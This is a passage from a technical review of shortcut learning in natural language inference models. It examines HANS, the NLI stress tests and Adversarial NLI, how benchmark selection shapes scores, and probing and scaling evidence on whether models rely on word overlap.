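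Reasoning before answering may reduce reliance on surface cues. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) concludes that adding solved examples to the prompt is not enough and suggests that asking a model to write out its reasoning may help. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Grok 4.7 was the only model that reasoned before answering. It was also the only one that kept a similar share of its performance on MNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%) when nouns were removed. This result comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, and neither dataset isolates the overlap shortcut.

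### Contamination

HANS has been public since February 2019, so the pretraining data of later models may include its examples and labels. For MT-NLG, Smith and colleagues removed text that matched their evaluation tasks. This kind of filter catches exact copies but can miss reworded ones.

"Shortcuts or Memorisation?" examines the problem for MNLI. The OLMo models' pretraining text is public, and a search of an earlier version found parts of the premise for 21% of MNLI items but rarely found long hypotheses. Models did not handle damaged items better when the premise had appeared in that text. Only seven of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, and these went in both directions.

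The researchers also wrote 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026. They followed MNLI's writing instructions for some and avoided familiar cues, such as negation in contradictions, in others. All eight models scored between 93% and 100% on both kinds. When the nouns were missing, every model kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on those without the cues. Since no model could have memorised these pairs, the researchers attribute the difference to shortcuts.

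The study did not test HANS, so this evidence does not rule out contamination there. HANS is also unusually easy to learn from exposure, since a model that has learned its 30 templates need not remember any particular sentence. Filling the same templates with new words would rule out memorised sentences but not memorised templates, so a cleaner test would need constructions that HANS does not contain.

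Contamination is mainly a concern when scores are high. Llama 3.1 8B was released five years after HANS and still misclassified more than half of the non-entailment examples, so any HANS data in its pretraining corpus was not enough to teach it the answers.

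## Stress tests and Adversarial NLI

As on HANS, models with good MNLI accuracy did badly on two other tests from the same period, a group of stress tests and Adversarial NLI (ANLI). Weaker models scored low on these too, and stronger ones scored higher. But the causes of the low scores differ, so a similar curve can mean different things.

### Six stress tests

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, first analysed the errors of a recurrent network that was then among the best models on MNLI. They attributed 29% to word overlap. High overlap led to wrong entailment answers, and very low overlap led to wrong neutral answers. Another 13% involved negation words, 5% antonyms and 4% numbers. They then wrote programs to generate many more pairs with these and two other difficulties.

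| Test | How the program makes a pair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replaces one word of a sentence with its opposite | I love the Cinderella story. → I hate the Cinderella story. |
| Numerical reasoning | Changes a number or adds "more than" or "less than" | Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags. → Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags. |
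| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to an MNLI hypothesis | Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history. → The country's history has been turbulent and true is true. |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | The same premise → The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true. |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | The same premise with the five additions → The country's history has been turbulent. |
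| Spelling | Misspells one word of the hypothesis | A hypothesis such as "I saw Tipper with him at teh movie." |

The added phrases are tautologies, statements that are true in every situation. Joining one to a sentence does not change the sentence's truth conditions, so each pair keeps its original MNLI label.

Despite its name, the word-overlap test lowers the overlap between premise and hypothesis. If all six words of a hypothesis occur in the premise, adding four words that don't reduces overlap from 100% to 60%. A model that relies on overlap will tend to miss real entailments as a result. Naik and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Entailment or contradiction pairs wrongly labelled neutral made up 33–39% of the models' errors on the ordinary matched set, but 74–86% on the word-overlap test for five of the six models. HANS instead keeps overlap at 100% and tests whether models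 wrongly predict entailment.

### Stress-test scores before and after pretraining

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, later ran the same tests on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model. Where a test has two versions, the scores below are for the matched one.

| Test | Naik and colleagues' six models | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
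|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, unchanged | 63.5–74.2% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Antonyms | 6.3–36.4% | 64.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% |
| Numerical reasoning | 21.2–31.3% | 56.8% | 63.9% | 64.9% |
| Word overlap | 47.2–58.3% | 61.2% | 71.0% | 64.3% |
| Negation | 39.5–52.4% | 57.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Length mismatch | 48.0–63.7% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Spelling | 51.1–68.3% | 79.5% | 83.5% | 85.3% |

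The antonym and numerical tests are the most similar to HANS. Their hypotheses repeat nearly all of the premise, and the older models mostly failed by answering entailment. This mistake accounted for about 86% of errors on the antonym test, where the right answer is always contradiction, and 78% of the errors that the best and worst models shared on the numerical test. None of the six older models beat random guessing on the numerical test, although their MNLI accuracies differed by as much as almost 11 points. The pretrained models scored at least 25 points higher.

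Accuracy is low and then rises, but the table cannot show where the rise begins because it contains no model between 74.2% and 86.0% on MNLI, the range in which BERT-medium and BERT-base fall. The reason for the rise is also uncertain. Of the antonym pairs that the best and worst models both got right, 90% appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57% of those that both got wrong. A model may therefore do better because it has learned more antonyms, even if it still tends to predict entailment when word overlap is high.

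Accuracy improves much less on the word-overlap and negation tests, where it starts higher. Overlap itself may not cause the pretrained models' errors. Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis up to five times. The first copy lowered XLNet's accuracy by almost 20 points, but further copies raised it nearly to its original level. Each copy lowers the share of hypothesis words found in the premise, so if the model followed a simple overlap rule, its accuracy should have kept falling or stayed low.

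The direction of RoBERTa's errors is also puzzling. On the word-overlap test, BERT and XLNet mostly labelled entailment pairs neutral, but RoBERTa reportedly labelled neutral pairs entailment. On the numerical test, XLNet did best on entailment pairs and RoBERTa on neutral ones. Both contrasts would appear if the error analysis had swapped those two labels. A published RoBERTa model lists them in the opposite order from the Transformers library, so a mix-up is possible, though Aspillaga and colleagues do not discuss one.

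Training on a few examples can remove some of these failures. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) fine-tuned two older MNLI models on small samples from each test. This closed the gap on word overlap and negation but did not significantly improve accuracy on spelling or length. It also closed the gap on numerical reasoning but lowered accuracy on MNLI.

A model trained on examples like those in a challenge set may close the gap without learning much. When Naik and colleagues added a copy of every training pair with "and false is not true" attached, one simple network reached 68.9% on the negation test, close to its MNLI accuracy. It scored 49.0% when the test used "green is not red" instead, because it had learned to ignore just the first phrase. BERT's gains from training on sentences with swapped subjects and objects carried over to other constructions, so they are better evidence of a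 general change.

Larger models narrowed the remaining gaps but did not close them. Among the 19 fine-tuned models that Gupta and colleagues compared, the best score on the hardest part of the stress tests was 76.8%, about 14 points below the same model's in-distribution accuracy. The best score on the easiest part was 90.6%, within a point of in-distribution accuracy.

### How annotators built ANLI

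Naik and colleagues chose their categories from one model's errors, but then generated pairs by rule, whether or not that model got them wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, selected individual pairs by whether a model failed on them. They collected the data as follows:

1. A crowdworker received a short passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label.
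2. A trained model judged the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave each label.
3. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
4. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, with a third to break a tie.
5. Pairs that passed this check supplied the development and test sets. The training set also included pairs that the model had got right.

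The first round used BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MNLI. For the second, Nie and colleagues used several RoBERTa models also trained on a fact-checking dataset and the first round's pairs. For the third, they added the second round's pairs to the RoBERTa models' training data and included passages from news, fiction and speech as well as Wikipedia. The three labels are equally common in the test sets, so chance accuracy is about 33%.

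The models improved over the rounds, with confirmed errors falling from 18.3% of the hypotheses in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. They were right most of the time even when people were trying to fool them, but the test sets contain only examples they got wrong.

### What selection does to a score

Suppose model A labels 900 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and a researcher keeps the other 100 as a test. A scores 0% on this test, though its accuracy on the original pairs was 90%. Another model's score depends on how many of A's 100 errors it shares:

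accuracy on the selected test = 1 − (errors shared with A / 100)

The figures below are invented to show what can happen.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 pairs | Errors shared with A | Accuracy on the selected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| A retrained with another seed | 90% | 75 | 25% |
| A model of a different design | 90% | 50 | 50% |
| A weaker model | 70% | 65 | 35% |
| A stronger model | 95% | 30 | 70% |

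The retrained copy of A is 20 points more accurate than the weaker model on the original pairs, but it does worse on the selected test. The calculation is the same whether A's errors all come from the overlap shortcut or from many different gaps in its knowledge.

ANLI has the same reversal. Nie and colleagues' BERT and RoBERTa, both trained only on SNLI and MNLI, scored as follows.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
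|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT scores zero on the first round because the workers selected test pairs that this model got wrong. RoBERTa does better than BERT on MNLI and the first round but worse on the other two rounds, where the workers selected pairs that other RoBERTa models got wrong. Those models had additional training, so they differ from the RoBERTa tested here, but models that start from the same pretrained weights evidently share many errors.

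Selection can flatten scores even on ordinary MNLI pairs. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied a filter called AFLite to MNLI's development set. AFLite trains simple classifiers on one model's internal representations, removes the pairs they usually get right, and repeats the process on the remaining pairs. Phang and colleagues then tested 18 fine-tuned models. Most scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none exceeded 45% on the pairs left after filtering with a DeBERTa model's representations.

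Filtering alone removed most of the difference between strong and weak models, without anyone writing harder sentences or targeting a particular rule. Some of the remaining pairs may have doubtful labels, because the original annotators had agreed less on the pairs left by stronger filtering models. ANLI's extra checks reduce this problem. An expert marked only 3–4% of a sample of its pairs as ambiguous or debatable.

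### A flat part on ANLI

Phang and colleagues' results on ANLI are the closest match to the HANS curve. Their 18 models, trained on MNLI and SNLI, ranged from 60.2% to 90.8% accuracy on MNLI. About half scored at chance on ANLI's first round. On the second and third rounds, most scored at chance, RoBERTa-large scored well below chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models scored above it. Those DeBERTa models were within about a point of RoBERTa-large on MNLI, so here too a small difference in MNLI accuracy accompanied a large difference on the challenge set.

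The overlap shortcut cannot explain much of this pattern. Nie and colleagues labelled 500 development pairs from each round by the kinds of inference they require, often more than one per pair. On average, 58% needed outside knowledge or additional facts, 27% involved numbers, and 23% involved "tricky" inferences such as wordplay or reordered sentences, the category nearest to HANS. A model could therefore improve on ANLI by learning more facts, without changing how it treats overlapping words. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) extended this kind of labelling to all three development sets.

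*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that prompted GPT-3 models smaller than the largest, which has 175 billion parameters, all scored almost exactly 33% on ANLI, or chance level, even with solved examples in the prompt. The largest showed what the paper calls "signs of life" on the third round, where it scored 40.2% with 50 examples, according to a table in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). This is clearly above chance, given an estimated standard deviation of 1.2 points. On the second round, however, the same model scored 34.0%, no better than guessing.

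Later models scored higher:

| Model | Training or prompting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA-PT, 137 billion parameters | No examples in the prompt | 39.6% | 39.9% | 39.3% |
| FLAN, 137 billion parameters | No examples in the prompt | 47.7% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| Best of Gupta and colleagues' 19 models | Fine-tuned on other NLI data | 66.0% | 53.5% | 49.6% |

FLAN is LaMDA-PT with further training on tasks phrased as instructions, so its gain of 4 to 8 points did not require a larger model.

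*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. The larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT on the third round of Adversarial NLI, but none exceeded 70% accuracy. All six were base models, without instruction training, and they answered without writing out their reasoning, so their scores probably understate what the models of 2026 can do.

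Madaan and colleagues also trained two Llama-style models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens and tested them during training with four examples in the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI. Its flat accuracy on HANS is not evidence of a shortcut, because it had not yet learned the task. MNLI scores from the same checkpoints are needed to distinguish a model that relies on a shortcut from one that has not learned the task.

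### Rising scores after training on ANLI

Higher scores are harder to interpret if the model has trained on ANLI. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) found that the 3-billion-parameter model T0 averaged 36.6% on the first round after 32 training examples and 51.2% after 512. It did almost as well, at 50.9%, when the prompts contained irrelevant instructions.

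Models trained on such examples may learn some cues from the hypothesis alone. Nie and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on full pairs from ANLI and other datasets and another on only the hypotheses. On ANLI's third round, the full-pair model scored 44.4% and the hypothesis-only model 42.8%, a difference of less than two points, even though entailment can't be properly judged without the premise. *PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports 48.2% on ANLI as a whole from hypotheses alone, compared with 54.0% from full pairs. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI stayed at or below chance on ANLI, so these cues matter mainly for models trained on ANLI itself.

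Training on ANLI teaches some transferable skills. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the numerical stress test from 62.1% to 80.6%, which makes sense given how many ANLI pairs involve numbers. Accuracy on antonyms rose from 81.6% to 85.9%, but it hardly changed on negation (61.9% to 62.2%) or word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%). In *CURRICULUM*, Chen and Gao (2022) tested models on 36 linguistic phenomena and found that even those trained on ANLI failed on many, especially those requiring common sense or deduction.

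### Chance levels across the sets

The same accuracy means different things on tests with different chance levels. One way to compare them is to ask how far a score has moved from chance *c* towards 100%:

corrected score = (accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

When scores are rescaled so that chance accuracy, *c*, is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%, an accuracy of 60% becomes 20% on HANS, where *c* is one half, but 40% on ANLI, where *c* is one third. GPT-3's accuracy of 40.2% on the third round of ANLI becomes about 10%.

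A model can also score low without guessing at random. One that always answers entailment gets 50% on HANS, 33% on ANLI and 0% on the antonym test. One that always answers contradiction gets 100% on the antonym test, even if it understands no antonyms. Scores far below chance therefore point to a consistent bias on the antonym test, but on ANLI they can result solely from how the examples were selected.

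| Set | What makes accuracy low | Chance | Is a flat stretch documented? | What a rise would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | The overlap shortcut fails on half the pairs | 50% | Yes, up to about 80% on MNLI | Better discrimination between entailment and non-entailment when overlap is complete |
| Antonym and numerical stress tests | One changed word or number reverses or removes an entailment | 33% | Partly: scores are low up to 74% on MNLI, with no results from there to 86% | Better knowledge of opposites or numbers, less reliance on overlap, or both |
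| Word-overlap and negation stress tests | The hypothesis contains an irrelevant phrase | 33% | No: even weak models score above chance | Ability to ignore the phrase, perhaps only that phrase |
| Length and spelling stress tests | The premise is padded or a word is misspelled | 33% | No | Tolerance of irrelevant text or typing errors |
| ANLI | Annotators kept pairs that fooled BERT or RoBERTa | 33% | Yes, for fine-tuned models and across GPT-3 sizes | Fewer errors in common with those models, for any reason, or use of hypothesis cues after training on ANLI |

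## Whether a HANS score shows that a model uses the overlap rule

A HANS score measures how often a model labels sentence pairs correctly, not how it chooses the labels. Researchers treat low scores as evidence that a model uses the overlap rule and high scores as evidence that it has stopped using it, but both inferences rely on an assumption about how the model chooses labels that HANS does not test.

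### From failure to the shortcut

The argument from a low score has four steps:

1. On the non-entailment half, the model answers entailment for almost every pair.
2. A model that follows the overlap shortcut would do the same.
3. No other cause is likely to produce these answers.
4. The model therefore follows the overlap shortcut.

The scores establish step 1 and the design of HANS guarantees step 2, so the argument depends on ruling out other causes.

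Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, propose one such cause. They fine-tuned two models on MNLI and tested them on HANS and on high-overlap pairs from the MNLI development set, where more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise.

| Model | HANS: entailment | HANS: non-entailment | High-overlap MNLI: entailment | High-overlap MNLI: non-entailment |
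|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

On HANS, RoBERTa-large scores 44 points lower on non-entailment than on entailment, but on MNLI the difference is only 3.5 points. Joshi and colleagues attribute the poor HANS results partly to constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". A model that has not learned how "probably" changes a sentence's meaning will get pairs that depend on it wrong whether or not it uses the overlap rule. If they are right, accuracy on MNLI's counterexamples may not carry over to HANS, although the two-group formula assumed that it would.

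But the two tests also differ in how much the sentences overlap. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, while a pair in the MNLI subset can have a new word in the hypothesis, such as "not", that determines the label. Complete-overlap counterexamples are so rare in MNLI that most non-entailment pairs in the subset probably have at least one new word.

Rajaee and colleagues' results with SNLI suggest that this difference matters. On non-entailment pairs, BERT scored 83.0% when overlap was nearly complete and 13.3% when it was complete. These scores are almost identical to BERT-base's 82.5% and 12.9% in the table, but all the SNLI pairs come from one dataset of sentences written by people. Accuracy can therefore drop this much on pairs with complete overlap even without HANS's templates. Some of the complete-overlap SNLI pairs may be mislabeled, which would make 13.3% too low.

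HANS sentences are also unusually short and repetitive. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, suggest that this hurt a model they had designed not to use overlap. Let *B* be the words that the two sentences share, *R* the rest of the text and *y* the label. The model chooses the label with the highest

*p*(*y* | *B*, *R*) = *p*(*R* | *y*, *B*) · *p*(*y* | *B*) / Σ *p*(*R* | *y*′, *B*) · *p*(*y*′ | *B*)

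where the sum runs over all three labels *y*′. The researchers set *p*(*y* | *B*) to one third for every label, so the shared words alone favour none of them. The model still scored only 50.7% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, 57.7% on subsequences and 53.2% on constituents.

Asael and colleagues point out that MNLI sentences often have 20 or 30 tokens and share only one or two, while HANS sentences are shorter and share all but one or two. The model also did poorly on ordinary inference, scoring 63.7% on MNLI. Its overall HANS accuracy was about 54%, the same as BERT-base's in the main curve, so a score near chance does not by itself show that a model uses the overlap rule.

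Debatable labels could be another cause. Neutral can be hard to separate from entailment as well as from contradiction. Someone who reads "Probably the artists saw the authors" might well accept "The artists saw the authors". However, the three linguists' 97% accuracy suggests that few pairs are this doubtful. Pairs with swapped subjects and objects also leave no such doubt, and BERT got them wrong every time in 2019.

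### Opposite results on the two halves

A stronger reply to all these objections is that the errors are one-sided. ESIM scored 99% on the entailment half and about 1% on the non-entailment half. A model using the overlap rule would score this way, whereas a model that found the sentences confusing should make mistakes on both halves, as the crowdworkers did.

The imbalance also appears outside HANS. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on an existing set of sentence pairs in which the premise makes a comparison, such as that a cat is nastier than a dog, and the hypothesis rearranges it. The vocabulary and construction both differ from those in HANS. After training on MNLI, BERT was right on all the entailed pairs but on only 26% to 28% of the non-entailed pairs.

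One-sided errors rule out random confusion, but a model that answers entailment for any unfamiliar pair would also make them. The SNLI results count against this explanation, because BERT usually got pairs with nearly complete overlap right, and these come from the same source as pairs with complete overlap. A more direct test would change one word in each HANS hypothesis, for example from "The lawyer visited the doctors" to "The lawyer visited the bankers". A model that relies on complete overlap should then tend to answer non-entailment, while one that answers entailment for any unfamiliar pair should still do so.

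### Differences between templates

A model that always used the overlap rule would score 0% on each of the 15 non-entailment templates. ESIM comes close, scoring no higher than 4% on any of them. BERT's scores range from 0% to 50%, matching this pattern on some templates but not on others.

The widest contrast is between two templates with the same kind of premise. "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" entails neither "The senators ran" nor "The professors recommended the doctor". The BERT model tested in 2019 rejected the first about half the time and never rejected the second. The contrast held across the 100 BERT runs that McCoy and colleagues later trained with different seeds. Accuracy in those runs averaged 41% on the subordinate clause, ranging from 14% to 70%, and never exceeded 3% on the main clause.

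McCoy and colleagues saw two possible reasons why BERT did worse on subsequences than on constituents. The subsequence examples might be harder, or BERT might follow a general rule with exceptions for some constructions. For subordinate clauses, the entailed templates help to decide between these explanations. BERT always accepted "The banker ran" after a premise beginning "Because the banker ran", although the overlap is just as complete there as with "unless". It had evidently learned something about the difference between these conjunctions. With main clauses, it always answered entailment after both "although" and "unless", so there is no sign that it had learned any difference.

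BERT's answers thus fit the overlap shortcut, except with particular words and constructions. The phrase "uses the shortcut" describes the model's behaviour well on passives and main clauses, but poorly on clauses after "unless".

### From success to giving up the shortcut

The argument from a high score also has a weak step:

1. On the non-entailment half, the model answers non-entailment for most pairs.
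2. A model that follows the overlap shortcut would answer entailment for all of them.
3. The model therefore does not follow the shortcut on most of these pairs.
4. It treats other pairs with complete overlap in the same way.
5. It has therefore given up the shortcut.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 goes beyond what the test covers. McCoy and colleagues checked a version of step 4 when they added HANS-like examples to MNLI. They trained BERT on 24 of the 30 kinds of example and tested it on the other six, repeating this until they had withheld every kind once.

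| Withheld kind | Example | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | Non-entailment | 100% |
| Clause after "unless" or "if" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | Non-entailment | 100% |
| Clause after "because" and similar words | Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | Entailment | 3% |
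| Passive, nouns kept in order | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | Non-entailment | 0% |
| Passive, nouns reversed | The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Entailment | 0% |

A high score on the non-entailment half of HANS can come from a new crude rule instead of a better understanding of the sentences. BERT scored 100% on clauses after "unless" but 3% on clauses after "because", so it had apparently learned to reject subordinate clauses in general. The version trained only on MNLI had accepted all the "because" examples. For the reversed passives, McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned from the other passives to reject any passive premise.

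### Garbled low-confidence examples

A model that does well on both halves may still go back to favouring entailment when it is unsure. Bhargava and colleagues' experiment with garbled low-confidence training examples supports this. Its two models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, had averaged 54–69% and 73–78% on HANS, depending on the training program. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each way of altering the characters.

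| Edit | BERT: entailment | BERT: neutral | BERT: contradiction | RoBERTa: entailment | RoBERTa: neutral | RoBERTa: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | +18.2 | +13.8 | −28.9 | +11.9 | +0.8 | −8.4 |
| Substitute | +35.5 | +1.6 | −23.9 | +20.4 | +5.9 | −17.6 |
| Swap | +23.8 | −1.6 | −15.5 | +18.1 | +3.3 | −13.9 |
| Delete | +31.7 | −11.2 | −10.3 | +18.4 | +5.8 | −16.3 |

Accuracy rose on entailment and fell on contradiction in all eight comparisons. If garbling only added noise, the answers should have shifted in no particular direction. A preference for the most common label cannot explain the pattern either, because MNLI has about equal numbers of each label.

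Bhargava and colleagues suggest that models which can no longer recognise subtler patterns rely on the overlap that remains. They warn that a model may score well on a generalisation benchmark and still be biased towards one label when its confidence is low. This bias matters most when false positives are much more or much less harmful than false negatives.

The experiment is better evidence that the model is biased towards entailment than that overlap causes the bias. Garbling reduces the number of shared words, so a model that counted them should have answered entailment less often. The edits may also have damaged the words that signal a contradiction, such as an opposite or a number, leaving the model no basis for rejecting the hypothesis. Comparing pairs that had high and low overlap before the edits would help separate these explanations. Stronger models may also behave differently,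 since the rise on entailment was smaller for RoBERTa than for BERT with every kind of edit.

### Information in the encoder

A model can also use the shortcut even when it has the information it needs to do better. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for that information in the encoder, which turns a sentence pair into a list of numbers that a small classifier then converts into a label. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, froze the encoder and fitted a new linear classifier to the HANS labels.

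The original BERT scored 97.7% on the entailment half and 32.4% on the non-entailment half, or 65.0% overall. The new classifier reached 95.6%, compared with 56.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Two runs that originally scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS reached 95.5% and 95.0% with new classifiers. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder captures knowledge that the original classifier fails to use. This is a reason not to infer from a low score that a model lacks the knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model's actual answers follow the overlap rule.

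HANS's construction may also partly explain the high figure. Each of the 30 templates has a single label, so a linear classifier only has to sort 30 kinds of sentence pair into two groups. It could do that using only information about sentence structure, without any representation of entailment. On PAWS, which isn't built from a short list of templates, the same method reached only 61.4%, compared with 57.2% for shuffled labels. Fitting the classifier on some HANS templates and testing it on others would show how much the result depends on the templates. Delbari and Pilehvar caution that linear separability may be too simple a measure of what a model understands.

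Delbari and Pilehvar also tried to remove the link between overlap and entailment from the training data. They sorted MNLI pairs by overlap into 100 groups and kept equal numbers of each label within every group, which left 235,000 pairs. BERT's accuracy fell to 79.1% on the entailment half of HANS and rose to 48.8% on the non-entailment half, for an overall score of 63.9%. They argue that HANS accuracy should have improved if the overlap heuristic were the main cause of the problem.

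However, the share of HANS pairs that BERT labeled as entailment fell from 83% to 65%, as expected if the link had encouraged that answer. Balancing weakened the response bias but did not make BERT better at distinguishing the two halves. It was very unlikely to do so, because it adds no counterexamples to the few in MNLI.

### Overlap in models that succeed

Giving up the shortcut does not have to mean ignoring overlap. Joshi and colleagues distinguish how necessary a feature is for a label from how sufficient it is. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label:

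necessity = *p*(label would not be *y* without the feature | feature present, label is *y*)

sufficiency = *p*(label would be *y* with the feature | feature absent, label is not *y*)

"The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The teacher paid the doctor". Replacing a shared word usually removes the entailment, so overlap has a high probability of necessity. Its probability of sufficiency is low because many pairs with high overlap are not entailments. A good model should therefore use overlap together with other information.

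To test this, Joshi and colleagues removed overlap from RoBERTa-large's internal representations by repeatedly finding a direction that predicted it and projecting that direction out. After about 300 rounds, overlap was much harder to recover, and accuracy on high-overlap non-entailment pairs had dropped sharply. So many rounds could also have removed other useful information, but removing an irrelevant cue in the same way (an artificial "!!" at the end of some hypotheses) had little effect on accuracy. Debiasing with product of experts did not erase overlap from the representations. A linear classifier could detect it with 90.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 91.3% after debiasing.

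Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found similar evidence by switching off parts of a fine-tuned BERT. They concentrated on BERT-base's 144 attention heads, the components that bring information from other words into each word's representation. They searched for smaller sets of components that reproduced the full model's predictions on MNLI, and replaced the output of each head outside a set with its average.

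Twelve searches produced subnetworks that had half the components switched off and scored within 3 points of the full model on MNLI. Their accuracy on clauses after "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One subnetwork scored 41.4% on swapped subjects and objects and 18.0% on "if" clauses, while another scored 19.5% on swaps and 50.2% on "if" clauses. Different parts of the model thus support different exceptions to the overlap rule, which fits BERT's uneven scores across templates. With 70% of the components switched off, the subnetworks got almost no counterexamples right but kept about 75% accuracy on ordinary pairs. This pattern resembles the results of small BERT models on the flat part of the curve.

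Nine attention heads appeared in all the subnetworks, including those that failed on HANS. The same nine were already present in training just before HANS accuracy began to rise. Four of them mainly link words that occur in both sentences. Removing these heads greatly reduced the full model's accuracy on the counterexamples, which should not happen if the model succeeded on HANS by abandoning overlap. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model learns to generalise by adding heads that build on the output of these nine heads. They report that the findings extend to RoBERTa and GPT-2, although their main analysis covers the four HANS templates on which BERT does best.

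### Conclusions that each pattern supports

| Scores on HANS | Example | Supported conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment half near 100%, every non-entailment template near 0% | ESIM in 2019 | The answers match the overlap shortcut, and random confusion is not the cause | Whether the model accepts any unfamiliar pair, and whether it has information it does not use |
| Entailment half near 100%, non-entailment templates very uneven | BERT-base in 2019 | The shortcut fits some constructions, and the model makes exceptions for others | Whether an exception reflects grammar or a single cue word |
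| The two halves add up to about 100%, with neither near 0% | BERT-base after six epochs, lexical overlap part (62% and 44%) | The model barely tells the halves apart and does not follow the shortcut consistently | Whether it guesses or follows several rules that cancel out |
| Non-entailment half high, entailment half clearly lower | MT-NLG, lexical overlap part (98% and 64%) | The model does not follow the shortcut and is too ready to reject | Whether a new crude rule explains some of the correct answers |
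| Both halves high on every template | BERT trained on examples of all 30 kinds | The model separates these constructions correctly | Its behaviour on other constructions and when its confidence is low |
| Overall score near 50%, halves not reported | Asael and colleagues' generative model | The model does not separate the halves well | Whether it follows the shortcut at all |

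## Abandoned shortcuts, U-shaped scaling and emergent abilities

BERT models learn the overlap shortcut early in fine-tuning and partly drop it later. Research on much larger models describes similar reversals as U-shaped scaling and similar sudden gains as emergent abilities. Plots from that research can look like the HANS curve even when they show something different.

### Four shapes and their horizontal axes

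| Shape | What accuracy does from left to right | Usual horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-then-rising | Stays near chance, then climbs | In-distribution accuracy, here on MNLI |
| Inverse scaling | Falls | Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training |
| U-shaped scaling | Falls, then rises, though not always back to where it began | Training compute or number of parameters |
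| Emergence | Stays near chance, then rises sharply to well above it | Training compute or number of parameters |

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) defines inverse scaling as task performance getting worse as loss on the original training objective improves, with compute used as a proxy for that loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and adds that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. "Flat-then-rising" describes only the shape of a curve, not whether the rise could have been predicted.

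How sharp the bend looks depends on the horizontal axis. When HANS accuracy is plotted against MNLI accuracy, the curve is more than a hundred times as steep from BERT-base to BERT-large as in the flat part. When it is plotted against the number of parameters on a logarithmic scale, HANS accuracy rises by about 1 point per tenfold increase in parameters from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, and by about 37 points per tenfold increase from BERT-base to BERT-large. The curve still bends, but the ratio of the slopes is about 36. MNLI accuracy grows more slowly among the larger models, so an MNLI axis places them closer together and makes the climb look steeper.

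BERT-base's HANS accuracy rises gradually when plotted against epochs but almost vertically when plotted against MNLI accuracy, because its MNLI accuracy levels off long before its HANS accuracy does.

Parameter count and compute do not always rise together. In their paper on emergence, Wei and colleagues note that Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but used similar compute. They also found 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. ALBERT-base is a similar exception on HANS, where it scores well with only about 11 million parameters.

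### A U in one half and a flat line overall

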